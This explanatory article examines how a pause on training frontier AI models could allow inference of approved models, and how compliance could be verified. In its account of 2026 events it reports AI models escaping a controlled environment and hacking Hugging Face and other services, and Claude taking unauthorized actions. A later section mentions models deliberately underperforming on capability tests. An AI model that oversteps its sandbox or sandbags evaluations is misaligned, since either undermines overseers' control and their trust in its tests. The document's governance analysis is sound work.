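# Allowing AI inference during a training pause: approved models, covert training and how to verify the difference

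## What is a training pause that still lets AI models run?

A training pause is a halt, by law, treaty or company decision, to training AI models more capable than those that already exist. Existing models could stay in use, so chatbots could still answer questions and coding assistants could still write software. In the usual version, the parties agree on a list of approved models, and data centres may run anything on the list. Such a pause is hard to verify because running a model and training one use the same machines.

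### Training and inference

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

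Training changes a model's weights. The software runs text through the model and measures how badly the model predicted it. It then works backwards through the arithmetic to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this many times with more text.

Developers measure this work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP to process one token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights, which takes about 4N more, for a total of roughly 6N FLOP per token. For a model with 100 billion weights, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. That is under a second of arithmetic for one modern AI chip, though in practice the chip takes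 longer because it spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Training the same model on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as 30 billion such answers. A popular service can produce answers on that scale, so the chips that serve the public are numerous enough to matter if someone uses them for training.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and other data. Its error is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Raising *e* to that average gives the model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Pretraining can last for months and occupy tens of thousands of chips, as Dario Amodei, chief executive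 of the AI company Anthropic, explained in a 2024 interview described in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the software updates the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The scorer may be a person who rates answers or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. Suppose a model tries a programming problem sixteen times and five attempts pass. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average score is about 0.31. A common version of the method subtracts this average from each score, which gives each passing attempt a weighting of 0.69 and each failing one −0.31. The update then raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in each attempt according to its weighting. Generating the attempts, which specialists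 call rollouts, is inference, and only the update is training.

### Why the chips do not settle the matter

Training and inference both run on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's equivalent, tensor processing units (TPUs). These chips perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, and multiplication is most of the work in both cases. Operators mount the chips in racks, which are cabinets with very fast links between the chips inside. The weights of a leading model usually do not fit on one chip, so a group of chips, sometimes a whole rack, runs the model together. A large pretraining run connects many racks so that they work as a single machine, because each group of chips has to incorporate the weight changes that the others calculate.

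Training needs more memory than inference, to hold intermediate results, and at scale it also needs heavy traffic between racks. Several ideas for policing a pause rely on these two differences. But a rack bought to serve customers normally has the hardware to take part in training too, so the operator can switch it over by loading different software.

A pause that switched off every AI chip would be easy to verify, because a data centre without power cannot train anything. If inference may continue, the chips keep running, and an inspector who counts them and reads the electricity meter learns how much computation the site can do but little about whether it is training models or running inference. A promise to run only inference therefore has to be checked in some other way. Even a perfect record of inference would not show whether the outputs went to customers or were used to train another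 model.

### Who pauses, and who has to be convinced

People use the word "pause" for commitments of quite different strengths. When a company pauses on its own, its managers decide what stops and when it restarts, and outsiders mostly have to take their word for both.

A domestic law would bind every developer in one country. A regulator could demand records, send inspectors and punish breaches, but only there. An international agreement would bind rival states, each of which would want proof that the other was complying. The party that must show compliance is called the prover, and the party that checks is called the verifier. Between rival states, the verifier has strong reason to suspect cheating, and the prover has military and commercial secrets that it will not share.

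People disagree about whether a domestic pause is worth having unless other countries pause too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, though he does want a slower pace and a US law to enforce it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that this conflates two positions. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties, and suspects that Amodei would still say no.

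The risk of the US losing its lead may also be smaller than people usually assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow closely behind US work. If so, a US slowdown would slow Chinese developers too, and limiting American companies' computing power would shrink the US lead but not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates, and they depend on how much Chinese progress comes from following US work. OpenAI has argued for an international body able to slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

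### Where things stood in late 2026

By early December 2026, several companies had temporarily stopped some of their training, though no law or treaty required them to.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the year's best-known public appeal about the pace of AI development. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They did not ask for a pause, but for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said such tools did not exist, while every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Later evidence supports the part of their warning about acceleration. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the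 training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI itself responsible for much of the gain.

The company pauses of the summer were a response to an incident in July, when models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, along with four other services. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

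OpenAI says it decided which work could go ahead based on security. All work involving Astra, its most capable family of models, had to meet the strictest safeguards. Some Astra training and evaluation already met them and went ahead, but "a significant number of workloads" had to wait for better protection.

Anthropic did something similar over the same weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models, after two incidents that came to light in late July. Anthropic itself spoke more narrowly of pauses in "some training environments" to give it time to install real-time monitoring and harden the sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which models practise, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company also moved around 150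 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing new features.

OpenAI's September pause went further. In November, the company said it had paused both training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). That description did not cover less capable models.

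In this pause, OpenAI stopped testing as well as training. Testing a model means running it, so the pause covered some inference too, which complicates the view that inference is harmless. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halt did not stop all new releases for long, since in early December thezvi's *AI #197* was already comparing GPT 6.2 Astra, "the latest frontier model", with its rivals.

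On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage that *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full, he gave two main reasons for the delay, to improve security for the model's weights and to improve alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits what people intend). No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

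Anthropic had also delayed the general release of some new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved. And it adopted an experimental rule, which *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes. After training a model that pushes the frontier forward, Anthropic waits 14 days before letting that model contribute to work on more capable ones. This rule limits inference by its purpose, since the model may still run during those 14 days for other uses, including safety work.

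Anthropic's smaller-scale internal research and development continued during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and its existing models stayed on sale. The announcement also did not cover reinforcement learning on models that had already finished pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and be using the time and chips for reinforcement learning, as it would have done anyway.

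Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the same doubt more forcefully, arguing that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The disclosure does seem to be fairly good evidence that the date changed, but it is no evidence of what the chips did in the meantime. Outside evaluators now working within Anthropic might be able to find out, though Mowshowitz writes that the AI companies have not yet given the full employee-like access they promised.

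The companies do not want to rely on this kind of restraint. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with perplexity as one of the measures, and cited the competitive disadvantage its September pause had caused. Common rules would spread the burden of pausing, but each company or country would also have to believe that the others had really stopped.

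Any pause that leaves the chips running raises two questions. Should inference continue at all, given its value and what it might make possible? If it does, how could anyone outside the data centre know that the chips are running only inference?

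## Should inference continue during a pause?

The main reason to let existing models run is that many people use them and pay for them. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). ChatGPT has about 100 million paying users, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts at 8.5% of its weekly users, implying a weekly total of nearly 1.2 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was $16.96 billion, according to the amended share prospectus described in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

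These figures are unaudited, and the two companies count differently. Anthropic includes everything that cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some such sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). Together the figures come to roughly $290 million a day. That is a crude measure of what switching off every model would cost, since it leaves out other developers and any value customers get beyond what they pay.

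Neither company could manage for long without this income. Even with it, OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter. Anthropic came close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million, but it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing. Under its largest contracts with Google and Amazon, it owes minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In a shutdown, the companies would therefore lose the income but still owe most of the costs, unless the law imposing it also cancelled the contracts.

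A pause that does less economic harm should also be easier to agree to and to keep. Three Berkeley professors make this case in Mint, where they summarise a proposal for a global pause of a decade or more that would keep the economic benefits of inference. They treat the agreement as a repeated game in which a country that cheats gains something now but may lose more later if the agreement collapses. Allowing inference makes cheating less attractive, because a government that already has its chatbots and coding tools would gain only the chance to train by leaving. Under a complete shutdown, it would also get those tools back immediately.

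### What the research chips could earn

A pause would also free the chips that developers now use for research, and the obvious use for them is serving more customers. How much capacity this would add depends on how a developer divides its computing. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 computing for research and training and half for inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* uses a slightly lower inference share, 40%.

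The best recent figures are for Anthropic, because it had to publish accounts before selling shares. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on computing, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users accounted for at most $0.64 billion, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

Suppose Anthropic had used all of that $5.93 billion of computing to serve paying customers. Its paid service brought in $16.29 billion, or about $6.84 for every dollar spent on computing. At the same rate, the research chips would have brought in another $40.6 billion in six months. This assumes that the research chips serve customers as well as the others, that Anthropic's staff could do without Claude, and that enough customers would buy at current prices to use three and a half times the present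 capacity.

The last assumption is the weakest. If Anthropic had to cut prices to fill the extra capacity, the result would depend heavily on whether existing customers got the discount as well:

| Price, compared with now | Change in half-year revenue if only new sales are discounted | Change if every customer pays the lower price |
|---|---|---|
| The same | +$40.6 billion | +$40.6 billion |
| Half | +$20.3 billion | +$12.1 billion |
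| A quarter | +$10.1 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Anthropic says in its prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute", but it was trying to sell shares and gave no figure for the excess. Every other paused developer would also be moving its research chips to customers, so a steep fall in prices seems likely. There may already be a hint of this in Anthropic's revenue per dollar of total computing, which was $2.08 in the second quarter. The nearly $10 billion of third-quarter computing reported in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* implies about $1.70 for the third. But the fall could equally mean that Anthropic gave more of its new chips to research.

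Even if everyone paid half price, the extra $12.1 billion would be about twice the cost of the research chips. The economic case therefore holds even with a large discount, though a deep enough one would eliminate it.

The number of chips a pause frees also depends on what it forbids. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training runs that produced its models. A rule that banned only final runs would free a small part of that computing. Developers could also use some of the freed chips for safety research, but an inspector would then have to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable.

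### The case for switching the chips off

A pause on training does nothing about models that already exist, such as the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July. If companies used their research chips to serve customers instead, they would run several times as many copies of such models. Regulators could leave the most capable models off the approved list, but those are the ones companies most want to sell.

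The total work done by approved models could also keep growing during a pause, even if the models themselves did not change. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If an approved model is dangerous mainly because someone could run a very large number of copies at once, the danger would keep growing during the pause.

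Inference revenue also helps pay for chips that could be used for training after the pause. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, while its revenue at the third-quarter pace is about $68 billion a year. If customers keep paying during a pause, more chips will arrive and be ready for training when it ends. Cutting off that revenue would reduce future orders but have less effect on the chips already installed, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which would still have it if the two AI companies failed.

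The Berkeley professors also worry that, with no new frontier models allowed, the developers of the approved ones could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. That would give these companies a reason to support the pause and to keep competitors' models off the approved list.

Allowing inference would also give inspectors more work. They could seal the power supply of an idle chip, but they would have to keep checking a running one for as long as the pause lasts. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers used computing equivalent to about 6.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit), by Epoch AI's central estimates. That was probably less than half the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, and the total has grown quickly since.

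Allowing inference also gives anyone who trains a model secretly an innocent explanation for running the chips. The Berkeley professors argue that secretly training a model well beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the cheat would have to keep persuading the world that the chips were doing something like lucrative inference. They find this reassuring because the deception would be hard to keep up. But in a complete shutdown the cheat would not have that excuse, and any large AI data centre drawing power would be evidence of a violation.

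The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts of AI development, thinks the answer depends on who is pausing and how well they have prepared. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could pause its own companies almost immediately by requiring them to use all their computing power to serve outside customers and leave any remaining chips idle. Auditors inside the companies, whistleblower protections and harsh penalties would probably be enough to enforce this.

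Checks that are enough for companies probably would not be enough between rival states. A government can tamper with hardware and supply chains in ways that a company is unlikely to try, and the two sides might take a long time just to agree on the auditors. The AI Futures Project says that if nobody had prepared, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its graphics processors for a time. It thinks a reliable inference-only arrangement could be in place fairly quickly if the equipment had been designed and tested in advance.

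This seems right about verification, but such a shutdown would affect far more than the AI companies. Probably more than half of the world's AI computing power is used by others, for example to choose advertisements and recommend videos. Governments would have to switch off chips whose owners have never trained a frontier model, or quickly decide which chips were harmless.

### The overhang objection

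An overhang is a stock of unused resources for making AI more capable that builds up during a pause and becomes available all at once when the pause ends. Chips are the clearest example. If the world stops training for five years but keeps making chips, the first developer to resume will have far more computing power than anyone had before the pause.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the fullest version of the objection in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The paper criticises *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario opens with a temporary halt to new training runs, probably enforced by verifying that chips do only inference. The two countries then hold back software improvements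 while the stock of chips continues to grow.

Forethought is concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases would make it 25 times faster, and four about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

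Ideas also accumulate during a pause. Under Plan A, companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could immediately use all the forbidden ones. A simpler pause could have a similar problem. The AI Futures Project warns that companies restricted to inference might stockpile data for later training, and that human researchers would keep making models cheaper to run.

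Forethought concludes that a faster explosion is more dangerous if the agreement breaks down, because nobody has time to notice and correct mistakes. It also concludes that a faster explosion makes a breakdown more likely. As chips spread, more companies and countries would have enough of them to try to build superintelligence, and a government that believes a rival could do so in a week has a strong reason to move first.

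How bad this is depends on what would have happened without a pause. Forethought concedes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make matters worse. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion that carried a 10% risk of extinction, the extra chips could create that risk.

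The overhang objection applies less directly to inference than it first appears to. The overhang depends on how many usable chips exist when the pause ends, including those left idle in a sealed warehouse, since their owner can plug them back in. Inference adds to that number mainly by earning money to buy more chips, so a pause could allow inference and still limit the overhang if it stopped the manufacture of new training chips.

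### Destroying the chips if someone cheats

Plan A aims to deter cheating by threatening to destroy the chips, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips work only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China. China puts its data centres in Canada and depends on messages from the United States. If either country catches the other cheating, it stops the messages and destroys the other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the agreement was meant to hold even if each side assumed the other was trying as hard as it could to cheat.

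Forethought doubts that the arrangement would hold. By 2040 an intelligence explosion might be over within a day, so the other side would have to discover the violation and destroy the chips within hours. The violator could spend the preceding months disabling the shutdown mechanism, preparing to defend its data centres and copying its new models elsewhere. A third power would make enforcement harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so neither could stop Europe alone.

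Forethought's main concern is whether the victim would actually attack the cheat's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. Here the same fear protects the cheat. In Forethought's scenario, if China destroys American data centres, the United States will destroy China's. China starts with a little over half as much computing power as the United States and would be left with a tenth as much, because each country keeps some older chips in storage, safe from attack, and most of those are American. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the United States from rebuilding, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

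One fix Forethought suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but it would also give AI systems the authority to start a military strike. It depends on the systems being reliable, and a pause is partly meant to give people time to make them reliable.

Forethought prefers to stop building chips and chip factories and to let software improve slowly. It accepts that this has a safety drawback. Developers with plenty of computing power can use large models that write out their reasoning in readable words, but developers with less might turn to smaller models that reason in internal numbers, which nobody can easily follow. Still, starting with a ban on new chips keeps more options open, because governments can lift the ban if it proves to be a mistake, whereas owners would fight hard to keep chips that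 already exist.

This seems the better reply for a pause that allows inference, because it leaves current services running and does not require any government to carry out bombings. Chipmakers would certainly resist it, and Forethought itself cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against US export controls as a sign of how strong that resistance can be. The Berkeley professors would go further and gradually replace today's chips with ones that can run approved models but are impractical for training.

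### How much the length of the pause matters

The overhang grows with the length of the pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing would make an explosion five times faster, which means its speed rises roughly with computing to the power of 0.7. Computing capacity has recently been growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a six-week pause would make a later explosion about 8% faster, a one-year pause about twice as fast, and a three-year pause about seven times as fast. The estimate is speculative and chip production may slow, but the difference between weeks and years would remain large even if these figures were quite inaccurate. The overhang is therefore a weak objection to a pause like Anthropic's six-week delay, but a serious one to a decade-long treaty that lets chip production continue.

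*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that no pause can stop every secret project, and that the longer a pause lasts, the more likely it is that one succeeds. Allowing inference raises this risk somewhat if it helps a secret project hide, and lowers it somewhat if it keeps more countries inside the agreement and open to inspection.

The cost of a shutdown changes in the opposite way. At $290 million a day, a month without inference would cost OpenAI and Anthropic about $9 billion between them. Governments could compensate them for that if they thought the danger was great enough. Over several years, customers would have rebuilt their work around other tools, the companies would probably have failed, and public pressure to end the pause would be hard to resist. The economic case for inference is therefore strongest for long pauses. Because the overhang is also most dangerous in long pauses,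 they would need to allow inference while controlling the overhang.

The danger from approved models depends much less on how long the pause lasts. A model that could help someone carry out an attack is dangerous from the first week, so a short pause is no reason to keep it on the approved list.

Verification is hardest at the start, before inspectors have their equipment. This may not matter much for a pause within the United States, because auditors inside the companies could begin at once. The AI Futures Project also expects such a pause to last a year or so at most before Chinese developers catch up. A shutdown makes the most sense for an international pause agreed in a hurry. Governments would switch most of the chips off first and turn them back on as inspectors become able to check them.

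## What would pause proposals permit, and who would approve the models?

Some proposals limit how much training anyone may do without restricting inference. Others require AI chips to be used for inference, so that little or no chip time is left for training. Existing models would stay in service under both approaches. But the proposals differ widely on how far a developer may change those models, and they leave open most questions about which models to approve.

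### Limits on training

The most detailed rules are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop work towards superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts such work until it can be done safely, possibly for decades. The first version of the draft, from November 2025, sets these limits:

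| Size of the training run | Pretraining a new model | Further training of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Further training includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (training a finished model on a smaller set of examples to adjust its behaviour). It also includes any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect.

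The limit on new models is well below the frontier. Training a model with 100 billion weights on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times what the treaty would allow. The limits on fine-tuning are less restrictive. Training the same model takes about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a developer could fine-tune it on about 17 billion tokens without telling anyone, and on about 170 billion with approval.

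To get approval, a developer would have to open all its training code and data to inspectors and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, so an American company that wanted to fine-tune its own model on 20 billion tokens would need a Chinese inspector's consent.

The draft has no comparable limit on inference. Scher and colleagues see legitimate reasons to keep running services such as ChatGPT and doubt that governments could prevent inference entirely. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training, and developers had published the weights of many of them. The main condition is that operators must switch off any group of chips if inspectors cannot tell whether it is doing prohibited training.

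This permissive approach to inference depends on how capable existing models are. The MIRI team judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. The team wrote that if models could substantially automate AI research, a treaty would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive checks. METR has since found that AI caused much of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, so a treaty signed now would probably need inference controls that the draft lacks.

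To enforce its limits, the draft requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to keep it in a monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links between machines totaling more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same job. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack exceeds the registration threshold. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register, which they would update at least every 90 days.

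The team chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. It would reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit for further training, in about ten weeks. The registration rule is therefore much better at preventing large new models than illegal fine-tuning of existing ones, and anyone can download a model whose weights are public.

A version published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference keeps the limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and the 16-chip rule, and refers readers to the original for the treaty text. It warns that models trained at the limit may be much more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. It cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. The draft treaty tries to prevent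 this by restricting research on training methods, and it lets officials lower the limits.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) also proposes to limit training by counting operations, with a "Compute Pause Button". It leaves the exact limit to experts, who would revise it regularly. Its examples from other regulatory proposals include a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run, ten times MIRI's, and a cluster size equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times MIRI's.

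Their paper is mainly about hardware that would make the limits hard to break. One mechanism, offline licensing, gives each chip a budget of operations. Once the budget is used up, the chip stops or slows down severely until an authority renews its licence. The authority could bring about a pause very quickly by refusing to renew. But if a chip only counts operations, inference uses up its budget as well as training. At 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer, a data centre with a budget of 10²² FLOP could give 50 million answers before it needed a new licence. To keep services running, the authority would have to go on renewing licences, and the count would not show whether the chips had used the last one for inference or training.

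### Limits on what the chips do

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal for American companies would have the government set a minimum share of each company's computing that must go to inference for outside customers. A minimum of 100% would amount to a pause, since it would leave no computing for training. It would also stop the company's own researchers from using the models to develop better ones, because only inference for outside customers would count.

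The project sees the 100% rule as a stopgap while the government prepares something more permanent. If dangerous capabilities still seem far enough away, it thinks the government might do better to skip the pause and start with a looser rule. One such rule would reserve 70% of computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. The regulator would then not have to decide whether each experiment is about safety or capabilities, which the project thinks would be very difficult because much research is both. A company that used its safety share to make models more capable would pay for the computing and then give the results to its competitors. However, companies might keep their best models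 and methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less useful. The project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

To estimate the effect, the project used its own model of AI progress, with the median assumptions of two of its members. It assumed that the rule would begin when AI could fully automate software engineering, which the team's median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. It also assumed that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing would, so the rule would have the same effect as a 90% minimum for outside customers. In these projections, capabilities still grow, but more slowly. Most of the extra time comes while models are relatively weak, though the project thinks extra time would be more valuable later, when progress is more dangerous and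 AI could help more with safety.

A fixed percentage also becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. Cutting Anthropic's share for research and internal use from 66% to the projected 10% would reduce that computing by about 85%. But if Anthropic's total computing grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's capacity recently did, then after two years 10% of it would be about as much as 66% is now. The 70% rule therefore looks like a way to slow development for a year or two. A longer pause would need a 100% minimum or a limit on the total amount of research computing.

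The percentages are far from settled. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an August 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, give another split, with 80% for customers and 20% for research and development. A fifth of a large company's computing could still support a lot of training unless another rule prevented it.

The project's Plan A scenario relies less on companies' accounts of how they use their chips. The deal would ban runaway intelligence explosions and delay superintelligence until 2040, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. For the opening halt, the United States and China would fit existing data centres with equipment meant to let the chips run models but not train them.

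Astral Codex Ten describes auditors who confirm that the equipment is in place and has not been tampered with, and others at the chip factories who make sure new chips go to the audited sites. The aim is for each country to know that at least 98.5% of the other's chips are in those sites. The remaining 1.5% could still be many chips, and converting the known data centres would not affect them.

Conversion has an advantage over a percentage rule because auditors would not have to decide what every job on a chip was for. But the equipment has to exist first, and Rodriguez and Cox list "inference-only retrofit kits" among the things engineers could usefully build. The scenario is also weak evidence that governments would accept such a deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it assumes the government does what its authors recommend.

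### Who would keep the list?

MIRI's draft lists approved training techniques but not approved models. The AI Futures Project's domestic proposal doesn't list approved models either, since it regulates shares of computing. Plan A describes in great detail how governments would see what the chips are doing, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that it has "no actual decision procedures". If that is right, the two governments would know what was running in each other's data centres but would not have agreed how to decide what should run there.

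Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to describing a system for approving models. Under what they call model locking, chips encrypt a model's weights during training. The developer can train and test the model, but nobody can use it outside the secured environment until an oversight body provides a key. The body could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators, and the system could require several parties to agree before releasing a model. The paper does not set out what the evaluators should look for. Locking also does not stop the developer from misusing the model internally. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that the hardware is one to five years away.

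The bodies created by MIRI's draft treaty could probably keep a list of approved models. The draft sets up a technical body with a director-general, overseen by a council whose first members are the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. If adding a model to the list needed both countries' consent, China could keep a new American product off the market for commercial reasons, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese one. If removing a model needed both countries' consent, either could block the removal of a dangerous model that its own companies sold.

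As one compromise, either country could suspend a model briefly while the technical body investigated, with a limit on how often each country could do this. The draft already limits challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) to 20 a year in any one country. A similar quota would make it harder to use suspensions to harm commercial rivals.

A purely American list would avoid this problem but could be misused. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could use safety judgements to punish a company it dislikes, and that the bias would be hard to prove. It thinks a rule on computing is safer in this respect because it applies equally to every frontier company. An approved list is more open to abuse because each entry is a decision about one company's product. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, but the proposals do not provide either for model approvals.

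### What should a model have to pass?

The simplest way to decide which models may run is by date. MIRI's draft treaty in effect does this, because any model that existed before the treaty may continue to run. Inspectors need only establish when training finished, and services continue without interruption. But the date doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would qualify under the date test in any treaty signed after that.

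The AI Futures Project also suggests an age rule, but only for AI research. As an alternative to limits on computing, models could help with this research only if they had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's 14-day delay is a much shorter version of the same idea. Waiting gives people time to discover a model's faults before it helps to build its successor, but auditors would have to decide which tasks counted as AI research.

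Testing a model's abilities is more directly relevant but less reliable. A company could train a model to deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could usually detect this, for example by fine-tuning the model on the same kind of task and seeing whether its performance jumps. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more doubtful about testing, since evaluators can look only for dangers they have thought of. They prefer to limit the size of training runs and use tests to decide when to lower that limit.

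The AI Futures Project's ideal rule would go further and limit the risk itself. Independent assessors would work inside each company and estimate the chance that its operations over the coming months would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. The project's illustrative limit is about 1% per company per month, which it admits is enormously high. With three companies, the total risk would be about 30% in a year. The limit is meant for a period when companies are still developing more powerful AI and trying to stay ahead of China. A pause that only keeps existing models running should be able to meet a much lower limit, though assessors would find it hard to measure a small risk with confidence.

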